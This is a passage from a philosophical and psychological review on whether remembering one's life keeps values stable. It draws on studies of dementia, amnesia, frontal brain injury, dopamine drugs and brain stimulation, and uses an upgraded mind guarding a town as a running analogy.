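Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied this question using real cases. They used online support groups to recruit 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, of patients with one of three diseases. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral conduct, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement, so they served as a comparison group.

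The relatives rated the severity of each symptom and how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 non-moral traits, such as humour and curiosity. They also answered four questions about how they perceived the patient's identity, including how far the patient was "still the same person underneath". The average answer to that question, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia.

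On all four questions combined, frontotemporal dementia and ALS differed by 1.54 standard deviations, which is very large. Alzheimer's and ALS differed by 1.05, and the two dementias by 0.45. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general disability doesn't explain the differences.

A statistical model then estimated how strongly each kind of change was associated with perceived loss of identity, with the others held fixed. On a scale where 0 means no relation, moral change scored 0.73 and loss of language 0.15. Memory loss scored −0.03 and change in non-moral personality about zero, and neither differed reliably from zero. Together, the measured factors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity. Relatives who saw more moral change also reported more damage to their relationship with the patient, and perceived loss of identity statistically accounted for that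 link.

The finding about memory is less secure among the Alzheimer's patients alone. Moral change scored 0.52 in one part of the article and 0.56 in another, while memory loss scored 0.28. With 114 patients, the memory figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero but too large to dismiss. Another weakness is that each patient's ratings all came from one relative, an average of eight years after that relative first noticed symptoms. A wife who feels that she lives with a stranger may for that reason remember her husband as having been more honest than he was.

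### Changes for the better, and changes people expect

People are more inclined to see someone as the same person after his values improve than after they get worse. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) had 140 people each read one of two invented versions of Phineas Gage's railway accident. The injury made a kind man cruel in one version and a cruel man kind in the other. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), readers gave the man who became cruel an average of 3.26 and the man who became kind an average of 2.61.

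Another 140 people judged either the original version of Parfit's Russian or a reversed one, in which the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and later wants to give it to them. The original averaged 3.63 and the reversed version 2.85, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. Both averages fall on the "same person" side of the midpoint. Typical readers therefore lean towards Beck's view that the nobleman survives, but less strongly when they see him getting worse.

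Tobia draws two possible conclusions. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, these intuitions are poor evidence about identity. If direction does matter, theories that count only the amount of change are wrong. Either way, the judgements are a poor guide to value stability. The cruel man who becomes kind has lost his values as completely as the kind man who becomes cruel, and his earlier self might have fought the change. Readers call him the same person more readily because they approve of the result. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of research on these judgements, reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none, which also suggests that the judgements depend partly on who makes them.

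A gain in intelligence might mislead observers in the same way. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes the mentally disabled Charlie Gordon brilliant before he declines again. Readers tend to see the brilliant Charlie as the real one and his decline as a kind of death, even though he ends up much as he began and, on one critic's reading, the operation also makes him crueller and more selfish. If readers respond that way to an upgraded mind, its brilliance could distract them from its neglect of the town.

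Expectations matter as well. In their second study, Molouki and Bartels had 299 people pick traits of their own that they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. Imagining a decline in a trait produced a rating of 72 if they had expected the trait to stay the same, but 39 if they had expected it to get worse. Desires had a similar effect in a third study, where failing to improve a trait that people wanted to improve made them feel less like themselves than improving it did (33 versus 15). People's idea of themselves seems to include how they expect or hope to develop.

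A mind that foresaw its values drifting might therefore still feel continuous as they drifted. The young Russian expected his ideals to fade, but he still refused to count the later man as himself. Someone less determined could take the same forecast as permission to let their ideals fade.

Not every study finds that morality matters most to identity. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which whether people judged someone to be the same person depended directly on whether that person kept their purpose, and not on whether they kept their moral character. What the upgraded mind would lose is closer to purpose than to moral decency, so if this result holds up, it would make the mind's change look more serious.

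### The same person or just a similar one?

People sometimes say "He's a different person now" to mean that someone has changed a lot. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that the studies of moral change measure this kind of similarity rather than identity in the strict sense. For example, if Jim loses his conscience, he still owes the debts he had before. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to answer this argument in *The moral self and moral duties* by asking about obligations, reasoning that people owe special duties to a particular person, however much that person changes.

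In one study, 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. In different versions, the patients' minds were unchanged, they had lost all their memories, or they had lost their moral conscience. Only one patient could receive a life-saving injection. The share of participants who chose to save neither patient was 7% when the minds were unchanged, 5% after memory loss and 23% after the loss of conscience. But this doesn't show that participants thought their loved one had gone, because the patients without a conscience were also indifferent to threats of torture against people they had once cared about, and some participants may not have wanted to save them for that reason.

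A second study asked 288 participants which patient they would take home and nurse. This time, losing one's conscience disrupted perceived identity no more than losing one's memory or having no mental change at all. The share who would care for neither patient was 28% after memory loss and 32% after the loss of conscience, too small a difference to be meaningful. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the original finding had disappeared.

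Memory also matters more when people have to decide between rival claimants. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, had 1,525 people consider accidents that split one person into two, then divide compensation money or settle an inheritance. Most relied on memory, personality and psychology, with some weight for the body and social ties. Many said both survivors were the original, which is impossible under strict identity because the survivors are not identical to each other. People evidently use "same person" in more than one sense, and the wording of a task can change which one they use.

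### Why a definition cannot keep values in place

Even if everyone agreed on who counts as the same person, that would not show whether a life story keeps values stable. In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which traits would change and which would stay, and the participants judged what to call the result. Their answers could not show whether Jim's memories would have protected his conscience. The study of relatives involved real changes, but it examined how memory loss and moral change each affected the way patients seemed to others, not whether memory had protected anyone's values.

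The moral findings might lead someone to define a mind by its values, but this definition wouldn't help predict whether a mind will keep caring about the town after its upgrades. By definition, any mind that continues through its upgrades still cares about the town. If it ignores the flood, the original mind has ended and another one now has its memories. No behaviour could count against the claim, and anyone using it to predict what the mind will do would first have to check the mind's values to find out whether it was still the same mind.

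Suppose a hundred minds go through the same upgrades with their memories intact, and sixty still protect the town. If identity depends on memory, all hundred survived and sixty kept their values. If it depends on values, only sixty survived, and all of them kept their values. The town is equally safe under both descriptions, though the second sounds more reassuring. We would still need to find out whether keeping their memories helped the sixty keep their values. Under the second definition, that becomes the question of whether memory helps a mind survive.

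Definitions of identity still matter for deciding who owes what to whom, as the wife's dilemma shows. A mind's beliefs about identity can also change what it does. The young Russian takes precautions because he thinks of losing his ideals as a kind of death, and a mind that thought the same way might refuse a risky upgrade. But his precautions protect his plan for the land rather than his ideals. They depend on a legal document and his wife's word, so they would work just as well if he forgot he had ever been a socialist.

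## Do people keep their values when they lose the memory of their lives?

Severe amnesia can take away most of a person's memory of their life but leave them able to talk, reason and choose, so it can be used to test whether values last without that memory. Kent Cochrane, known in research as K.C., is one of the best-studied cases. In 1981, at age 30, he suffered a severe brain injury in a motorcycle accident. He took part in more than 25 published studies before he died in 2014. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reviews those studies alongside the results of his autopsy.

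K.C. could not recall a single event from his life or imagine one in his future. In family photographs, he could name the people he had known before the accident but remembered nothing about the occasions. His intelligence was average, he could find his way around his old neighbourhood, and he could play the piano without remembering how he had learned. His playing shows that the effects of practice can outlast all memory of it, which supports the musical half of Strawson's comparison between ethical development and musical practice, although values may not work the same way.

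Another patient, H.M., lost the ability to form lasting new memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, remark that he kept a continuity of identity through the next forty years, although he remembered nothing he had done in that time. Their remark is about his sense of who he was and doesn't show what he cared about.

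K.C.'s character did change. Before the accident he spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras and took risks that probably led to several of his injuries. *Memory as Social Glue* describes the later K.C. as friendly but tranquil and reserved, whereas he and others remembered his earlier self as thrill-seeking and extroverted. A taste for thrills may not have been one of his values, however. Losing his memories also may not have caused the change, because the accident damaged his frontal lobes too, and such damage can alter character even in people whose memories are intact.

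### Knowing one's own character

Klein's studies of amnesia tested whether people need to remember their past behaviour to know what they are like. W.J., an 18-year-old student, hit her head in a fall and temporarily lost her memory of the previous six or seven months, including her whole first term at college. Five days after the fall, she rated how well each of 80 adjectives described her at college. Four weeks later, with her memories back, she did so again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two students without amnesia. Her ratings of herself at high school matched her later college ratings less well, at 0.53, so she wasn't simply describing herself as she remembered being at high school.

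W.J. is unusual because the researchers could compare the same person with and without her memories, but she had lost only a few months of memories. D.B. had lost all his memories of events. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, read him 24 words, such as "lonely" and "river", and asked for a memory related to each. He never produced one, while two healthy people of about his age did every time. He also answered only 42% of questions about the facts of his life correctly, compared with 92% for the other two.

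D.B. nevertheless knew his own traits about as well as the healthy participants knew theirs. His ratings of himself correlated at 0.69 from one week to the next and at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, compared with 0.74 and 0.62 for the healthy pairs. He did much worse at describing his daughter, and his ratings of her correlated at only 0.23 with her own. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, writes that he and his colleagues had yet to find a group of patients who couldn't reliably report their own traits. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence against this. Its patient S.G., who lost his memory of the past after his brain was starved of oxygen, was less certain than usual about his own traits.

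People with amnesia can also give consistent but outdated descriptions of themselves. *Who Are You?* reports on seven people who could not form new memories and who rated their own personalities repeatedly over a year. Their ratings barely changed but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The difference shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before their brain injuries, which suggests that the patients were describing their former selves. Their consistent ratings were therefore poor evidence that their personalities had stayed the same.

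### Waiting for a larger reward

Choices between money now and more money later come closer than trait ratings to measuring what a person cares about. Someone who would take $60 today over $100 in a year, but would turn down $50, values the later $100 at between $50 and $60 now. Donna Kwan and colleagues gave K.C. such choices and found that he still took the future into account, although he could not imagine the next year. According to Gao and colleagues, he also discounted large sums less steeply than small ones, as healthy people do. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he mostly agreed with statements that expressed a warm view of the past or a concern for the future.

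*Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which people with amnesia discounted delayed rewards about as much as healthy people did. When the researchers prompted both groups to imagine spending the money, the healthy people became more patient and the people with amnesia did not. It seems that people can care about the future without imagining it, and that imagining it can strengthen this concern.

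Memory loss can also make people seem indifferent to things they care about. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay large sums but lose players money overall. K.C. did badly at it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-injury research, reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, never came to prefer any deck. They presumably wanted to win but failed to learn which decks were good. A mind that had forgotten its history might likewise leave the town's levee unrepaired because it didn't know the levee was failing.

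### Would you shoot one person to save the rest?

Moral dilemmas test priorities more directly. Healthy people are more likely to reject harming one person to save several when they vividly picture doing it than when they think about it abstractly. If picturing it vividly depends on episodic memory, people with amnesia should lean towards saving the greater number. Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, put such dilemmas to K.C. and other people with amnesia. K.C. strongly favoured saving the greater number, explaining each time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other patients had no such extreme preference, and one leaned towards refusing to do harm.

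*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports a shift in the opposite direction from K.C.'s. The study tested five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an autoimmune illness and 11 healthy men of similar age and ability. In 13 of the 50 scenarios, participants were asked whether they would do something terrible for the greater good. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew's oxygen only by shooting a dying man. The patients said yes to 33.8% of these questions and the healthy men to 65.0%.

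The two groups gave similar answers to every other kind of scenario; no patient, for example, would leave a bleeding man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats. The patients explained their answers to the hardest dilemmas as gut feelings about harming anyone, and said they hadn't pictured these scenes in any special detail. Most of the healthy men felt the same aversion but went on to consider the lives they would save. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the patients followed their emotional reaction because they could not visualise the consequences. The patients' skin also showed more emotional arousal than the healthy men's, even when they were deciding how to harvest turnips. General arousal therefore cannot by itself explain a difference that appeared only in the hardest dilemmas.

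These findings conflict less than they appear to. McCormick and colleagues asked "Would you...?", while Craver and colleagues asked what was morally acceptable, and a person can think shooting the crewman is acceptable but be unable to imagine doing it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the patients may also have differed in their moral outlook before they fell ill and in the extent of their memory loss and frontal damage.

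K.C. had lost far more of his memory than McCormick's patients had. Their hippocampi were on average 17% smaller than the healthy men's on the left and 12% smaller on the right, while K.C.'s were 83% and 91% smaller than those of a healthy comparison group. When McCormick's patients described events from their lives, they still gave about two-thirds as much episodic detail as healthy people. If losing one's life story made people refuse to do harm, K.C. should have refused most firmly, unless his frontal damage masked the effect. McCormick's patients may therefore have refused more because they had difficulty picturing consequences than because of any gap in their life stories.

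It is also unclear whether the five men's values had changed at all. Nobody knew how they would have answered before their illness, and they were a small group to compare with 11 others. A man who said he wouldn't shoot the crewman was also only answering a question on a screen, not actually facing that choice. A man who cannot picture the rescued crew might still care about them as much as he ever did. Relatives reported that the patients had become more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn, but these changes had more to do with how the men coped than with what they valued.

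### Is knowing one's traits already a life story?

Someone who believes that life stories keep values stable could reply that none of these patients had lost their story completely. K.C. knew many facts about his life, and D.B. knew what sort of person he was. On this view, such knowledge was a thin life story, which may have been enough. The title of one study, *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, lends the reply some support. However, K.C. could not reconstruct the details of fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well. Researchers disagree about whether such patients struggle to fit events together or only to supply the details.

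The reply depends on a very weak definition of a life story. If "I am stubborn" and "I went to that school" are enough, a mind could forget every event in its past and still have the kind of story that supposedly protects its values. Autobiographical continuity would then matter much less to the stability of those values than a short list of facts.

Some patients' self-descriptions stayed the same while their characters changed. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* discusses K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer add to her semantic memory. Dementia changed her personality, but she could not update her knowledge of her own traits to match. The seven patients who seemed to describe their former selves had a similar problem. In all these cases, a bare self-description survived but did not keep the person's character from changing. K.C., whose semantic memory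 was largely intact, could still update his self-description as his character changed. But brain damage is a powerful cause of change, and a self-description might still protect a person's character against a weaker one, such as boredom.

*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* offers a rival explanation, in which patients may judge their traits by examining how they feel and react now, instead of consulting a stored summary. W.J. might have known she was outgoing because she still felt outgoing. If so, her ratings were accurate because her dispositions had survived, and we can't infer from them whether a story had preserved those dispositions. This explanation fits K.R. less well, because looking inward should have revealed at least some of the change in her.

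An experiment could help to separate the two explanations. K.C. could learn a few new facts if researchers repeated them often enough, so other people with amnesia might too. Researchers could recruit people with amnesia who used to give to an animal shelter but no longer know it. They could teach half of them this fact about themselves and the other half something irrelevant, then give everyone money and a chance to donate some. If the first half gave more, knowing even one fact about their past would seem to influence what people do. If both halves gave as generously as their old bank records showed, the value would have survived without that knowledge. The records would also show how people behaved before they lost their memories, which the existing studies did not measure.

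### Values from before the injury

All these patients had years to form their values before they lost their memories, and *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* suggests that those years matter. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. The patients judged wrongdoing less harshly than healthy people did and gave less mature moral reasons, but those who reported having been delinquent before their illness tended to reason worst. Some of what looks like moral damage may therefore predate the illness, though the researchers relied on people with poor memories to describe their own pasts.

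A life story might help people acquire values even if they can later keep those values without it. It might also matter most when something puts the values under pressure, as a radical enhancement would. Amnesia doesn't test this well. K.C.'s accident took away his memories of his life and also damaged other parts of his brain, so nobody can tell whether he would have changed less had he kept those memories.

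### Erasing a memory on purpose

González-Márquez (2023), in *Neuromodulation and memory*, discusses brain implants that could erase particular memories or dull the feelings attached to them. Researchers have weakened memories in rodents and other animals, but using implants this way in people is still theoretical. González-Márquez imagines a man who was traumatised as a child and later founded a charity for victims of abuse. An implant erases the memory and relieves his distress, but he loses interest in the charity and looks for better-paid work. González-Márquez argues that this harms his identity, because he can no longer make sense of what he spent decades doing, and worries that dulling painful memories could also weaken people's will to fight injustice.

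The example assumes that the man's concern for victims still depends on the memory that produced it. K.C. still cared about the future even though he couldn't remember anything that had taught him to, so a value may outlast the memories that produced it. But an implant could also dull the emotion attached to other memories, and the man's concern may depend on that emotion. He could then read in his old diaries why he founded the charity and still not want to run it.

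## Do people keep their values when their memories survive a change in the brain?

Some brain injuries and diseases change how people behave but leave most of their memories intact. If remembering their lives were enough to keep people's values stable, these patients should still care about what they cared about before.

### Phineas Gage

The most famous case, that of Phineas Gage, is also one of the worst documented. Gage was a 25-year-old railway foreman preparing to blast rock near Cavendish, Vermont, when the charge went off early and drove an iron rod through his skull, destroying part of his frontal lobe. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on such injuries, quotes the local doctor who treated him, John Harlow, as saying that Gage's memory was "as perfect as ever", although he would not have taken a thousand dollars for a few pebbles from a riverbed. Harlow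 also wrote that Gage, who had been steady and businesslike, became profane, impatient of advice and quick to abandon his own plans.

Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, explains how little evidence supports this picture. Harlow published his detailed account twenty years after the accident and eight years after Gage died. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who spent about two months with Gage roughly a year after the accident, declared him completely restored in body and mind. Both doctors may have seen what they expected to see, because Harlow leaned towards phrenology, which gave each character trait its own place in the brain, and Bigelow opposed such theories.

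Later writers mostly repeated Harlow's account and added to it. Of the 25 journal articles discussing Gage that Schleim assessed, 23 reported that his personality changed, and 13 described behaviour like a psychopath's, such as frequent lying or violence. Only four mentioned that he found new work and led a fairly stable life. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013), for example, reports that his employers refused to take him back, then turns immediately to the case's lessons for brain science.

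Gage worked with horses in New Hampshire and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, keeping to a timetable and dealing with passengers. A doctor who knew him there reported no mental impairment. Schleim still thinks it likely that Gage behaved differently after the accident, at least for a time, but points out that fever, shock, a damaged face and the loss of his job could all have contributed.

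The historians Malcolm Macmillan and Matthew Lena suggest that the fixed routine of driving a stagecoach helped Gage recover. If so, he may have lost some of his self-control rather than his concern for other people, although a man who cares only about his wages can also become reliable when he has a timetable to follow. Harlow's description doesn't settle the question, because it reports what Gage's friends and employers thought of him but not what Gage thought had happened to him.

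### The accountant who couldn't choose a restaurant

Doctors documented a later patient, E.V.R., much better. He was a successful accountant and community leader with a wife and two children. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour, which left both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, damaged. Afterwards he lost jobs because he was unreliable. He also went bankrupt in a business that others could see was a bad idea, and ended up living with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells the case, adds that he went through two divorces in two years and could take two hours or more to decide where to eat. His intelligence and memory were above average.

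Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described E.V.R. in 1985, called his condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains that they contrasted him with people who become psychopaths while growing up and never learn acceptable behaviour. E.V.R. had learned it and practised it for most of his life.

E.V.R. also kept his social knowledge. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict what would follow from each, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that E.V.R., after listing many sensible options in one session, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

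### Losing a value or losing the power to act on it

E.V.R. might have stopped caring about his family and his work, so that he still knew moral rules but no longer felt moved to follow them. Or he might have gone on caring but lost the ability to turn his concern into decisions. Similarly, two upgraded minds could both fail to protect a town from a flood, one because it doesn't care about the town and the other because it cares but can't decide which sandbags to use before the levee breaks.

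The claim that a life story is enough to keep values stable would be refuted by someone who remembers their life but no longer cares about what they valued. It would not be refuted by someone who still cares but can't act on it, since they have kept their values and their life story may have helped. This difference also affects what we can learn from brain injury about radical enhancement, which would normally give a mind more power to carry out its aims. If patients like E.V.R. have lost only that power, we can learn little from their cases about an enhanced mind. But if they have stopped caring while remembering everything, an enhancement that changed how motivation works might have the same effect.

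Offering help is one way to distinguish people who still care from people who have stopped caring. Those who still care should accept reminders, routines and advice, and do better with them, while those who have stopped have no reason to bother. One set of experiments comes close to this test. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that patients with damage to this region are poor at recognising emotions in faces, partly because they look less at the eyes. When researchers told them to look at the eyes, they improved. A husband who misses his wife's distress for this reason may seem not to care about her when he does.

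The same explanation qualifies the finding that E.V.R.'s social knowledge was intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found that 20 patients were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Patients can evidently know what to do when someone is upset but fail to notice that the person is upset.

### Choices with money and feelings

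Many of these patients have trouble with choices that have nothing to do with morality. In the Iowa Gambling Task, which K.C. also did badly at, healthy players start to sweat slightly before they draw from a losing deck, and they learn to avoid it. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with ventromedial damage who kept drawing from the losing decks and showed no such reaction. Other patients chose inconsistently among simple items. Someone who preferred A to B and B to C might still pick C over A. In another study, patients kept choosing foods they had just eaten their fill of. These results suggest that the patients had trouble keeping track of what things are worth, which is different from acquiring new values.

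Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex also discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people, but K.C. and other people with amnesia still gave weight to future rewards. Patience seems to depend more on an intact ventromedial cortex than on an intact memory of one's life, though nobody tested the two groups side by side.

Experiments with money give better evidence of lost concern for others than questionnaires do, because patients make real choices. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients shared less with anonymous partners and were less trustworthy about repaying them. In another experiment, participants overheard a stranger describing a personal tragedy and then had to divide money. Healthy people gave more to a partner they thought was suffering, but the patients didn't. However, the patients may have failed to register the stranger's distress, rather than cared less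 about it.

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate willingness to empathise from ability. The researchers tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. Before each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The ventromedial patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy group. In a second task, participants chose between considering their own reaction to a picture and another person's. All three groups chose the other person's about a third of the time.

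The researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to avoid empathy, so the result favours the view that these patients are still willing to empathise but lack the ability. The support is weak, because the study had too few patients to detect anything but a large difference, and choosing a deck of cards doesn't commit anyone to helping a child. Healthy people also found it much harder to concentrate on feelings than to describe appearances, whereas the ventromedial patients reported little difference, perhaps because they felt less empathy and so found the task easy.

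### Can someone believe an act is wrong and not care?

Philosophers have argued about these patients because they seem to be counterexamples to motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that patients with acquired sociopathy show this view to be false, because they make normal moral judgements but are not motivated to act on them.

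Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not hold the moral beliefs they express. They might only be reasoning hypothetically, as anyone can work out what would follow if slavery were wrong. Roskies answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that hypothetical reasoning cannot explain why patients give ordinary answers to direct questions, such as whether it is wrong to sell human beings. To answer yes, they have to accept a moral claim, not just work out what follows from it. Roskies proposes that the ventromedial cortex carries signals from moral thought to the systems for emotion and motivation, and that damage cuts this connection but leaves the beliefs intact.

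If Roskies is right, the patients still endorse honesty on reflection but are no longer disposed to pursue it. Honesty is then no longer one of their operative values, even though their life story and stated values are intact. That would be a counterexample to the claim that an intact life story is enough to keep values stable.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, denies that the evidence goes that far. On her reading, the patients' judgements still motivate them, but the judgements they form when deciding what to do are weaker, and their desires for larger or quicker rewards outweigh them. The value would then have dropped in priority, like the town that moves from first place to ninth. The patients' steep discounting of delayed rewards fits Leary's account well. The evenings E.V.R. spent on restaurant plans don't fit either account very well, because at least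 part of his problem was that he couldn't settle on anything, and he had no moral judgement to ignore and no obvious temptation to give in to.

The patients often cannot help decide between these explanations. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the most reliable effects of ventromedial damage. Veterans with such injuries also reported less sadness, guilt and worthlessness than other veterans, but were just as likely to report physical symptoms of depression such as poor sleep. Someone who feels little guilt after breaking a promise gets less warning that their conduct no longer matches their principles.

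Some people with ventromedial damage have less sound life stories than E.V.R. because they confabulate, which means they report false memories without intending to deceive. Their accounts of their past and of how much they have changed are therefore doubtful evidence, and their cases cannot show how an intact life story affects values.

### Damage before the values have formed

The age at which the damage occurs matters a lot. A car ran over a girl when she was 15 months old, and a boy had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with well-adjusted siblings, and as adults both scored normally on most tests of intelligence and memory. Yet both stole, lied often and threatened or assaulted people, and neither showed remorse. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

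People who suffer similar injuries as adults rarely behave so badly, and they tend to do more harm to themselves than to others. Both groups are more willing than usual to approve of harming one person to save several. But according to Schneider and Koenigs, patients injured in childhood also endorsed violent acts that served only their own interests, which patients injured as adults reject as firmly as healthy people do.

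Roskies thinks that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but can keep using those concepts without it. She compares this with damage to the hippocampus, which stops people forming new memories but spares many old ones. On this view, E.V.R. was better off than the two young people because he had spent 35 years learning how to behave before his operation. What he learned could have lasted as habit and general knowledge, without depending on his life story.

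The childhood cases show that remembering one's upbringing is not enough to acquire the values it was meant to teach. They can't show that anyone lost their values, because these patients may never have had them. But only a handful of such patients exist, and the boy's injury was on one side of the brain while the girl's was on both.

### Frontotemporal dementia

In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, cells in the frontal and temporal lobes gradually die. In their 2011 criteria for the disease, Katya Rascovsky and colleagues describe people who become disinhibited or apathetic, lose sympathy for others, develop compulsive habits and change how they eat. Their planning suffers early, but the criteria describe their memory as relatively spared.

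Mario Mendez and colleagues reported in 2005 that 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia had committed acts such as unwanted sexual approaches, traffic offences or assaults. Only 2 of 28 patients with Alzheimer's disease had done so, although early Alzheimer's usually damages memory more than early frontotemporal dementia does. In interviews, the offenders with frontotemporal dementia knew that what they had done was wrong and said they couldn't stop themselves. They also said they felt remorse, but they didn't act on it or show concern for the consequences.

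What these patients said suggests a loss of self-control. Their indifference afterwards suggests that they may also have lost a value, because a man who hates his own outbursts can still apologise or ask someone else to hold the car keys. People who accept that they did wrong and have time to make amends, but don't care to, are more likely than E.V.R. to have lost a value. Apathy complicates this reading, since the disease can reduce the motivation to do anything at all.

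The disease can also destroy knowledge. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, distinguish knowing the consequences of social behaviour from knowing its meaning, and report that these patients can lose one kind of knowledge and keep the other. If a woman hurts her friend with a joke because she no longer foresees that it will be humiliating, she may still want to protect that friend, in which case her values would be the same even though her beliefs had changed.

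Later studies found that some patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia do about as badly on memory tests as people with Alzheimer's disease. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show that a patient's memories survived. A case can count as evidence against the idea that remembering one's life keeps values stable only if someone tested what that patient remembers.

### Gambling that starts and stops with a drug

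Reversible changes make a better experiment, because researchers can compare the same person with and without them. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and the pursuit of rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so.

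In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found that 13.6% had at least one of these four problems, and 5% had a gambling problem. Among patients who took a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of the four, compared with 6.9% of those who didn't. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so some of that gap may come from differences between the patients. But the behaviour usually eases when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug, which is stronger evidence that the drug causes it.

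A retired teacher who had never placed a bet might therefore lose her savings in a year, remember every visit to the casino, and stop once her prescription changed. She would have her life story the whole time, but it would not prevent the gambling, and she would not have to revise it to quit.

Whether her values changed depends on how she regarded the gambling at the time. If she hid her losses in shame and begged her doctor for help, she was fighting a craving, and her values had not changed. If she defended the casino as the best part of her life and was appalled only after the drug wore off, her values may have changed for a year and then changed back. The survey counted compulsive behaviour without separating these two cases, so its rates are an upper limit on how many patients' values changed in this way, and the true figure could be far lower.

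### Deep brain stimulation

Surgeons can also treat Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes that deliver a steady current deep in the brain. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off. Some patients and families have reported changes in personality, and in response philosophers have written a great deal about whether stimulation turns people into someone else.

Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen think the literature on deep brain stimulation and personality makes claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, they reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that a growing number discussed changes to personality, identity or the self, but very few original studies had looked for such changes in patients. Writers had often relied on one another or on the same few striking cases. With so few studies, nobody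 can say how often stimulation changes patients' values, but the shortage isn't evidence that it leaves them unchanged. Parkinson's disease itself, and the cut in medication that often follows surgery, can also alter a patient's mood and motivation.

A case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004 shows why it helps to ask patients both on and off stimulation. Brain stimulation allowed a 62-year-old Dutch man to move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the current turned down, he was clear-headed but severely disabled. His doctors could find no setting that avoided both problems, so they asked him to choose while the stimulation was off. He chose to have it on, knowing that he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital. His consent doesn't show that he endorsed what he would care about when manic, because he may have wanted only to move again.

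## When people convert or change their minds, does the life story resist or get rewritten?

People who convert to a religion or lose an argument have reasons to change, unlike people whose values are altered by a tumour or a drug, and they can weigh those reasons against everything they remember believing. Their life story should therefore have a better chance of protecting their values, if it can protect values at all, than it had with E.V.R. or with a patient whose medication made her gamble. But being able to think about their past also lets them retell it.

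### How stable values usually are

Psychologists measure how much values change in ordinary years by asking the same people to rate or rank Schwartz's values twice, some time apart. A correlation of 1 between the first and second answers for a value means everyone kept their place in the group, so whoever cared most about tradition still does. A correlation of 0 means people's first answers don't help predict their later ones.

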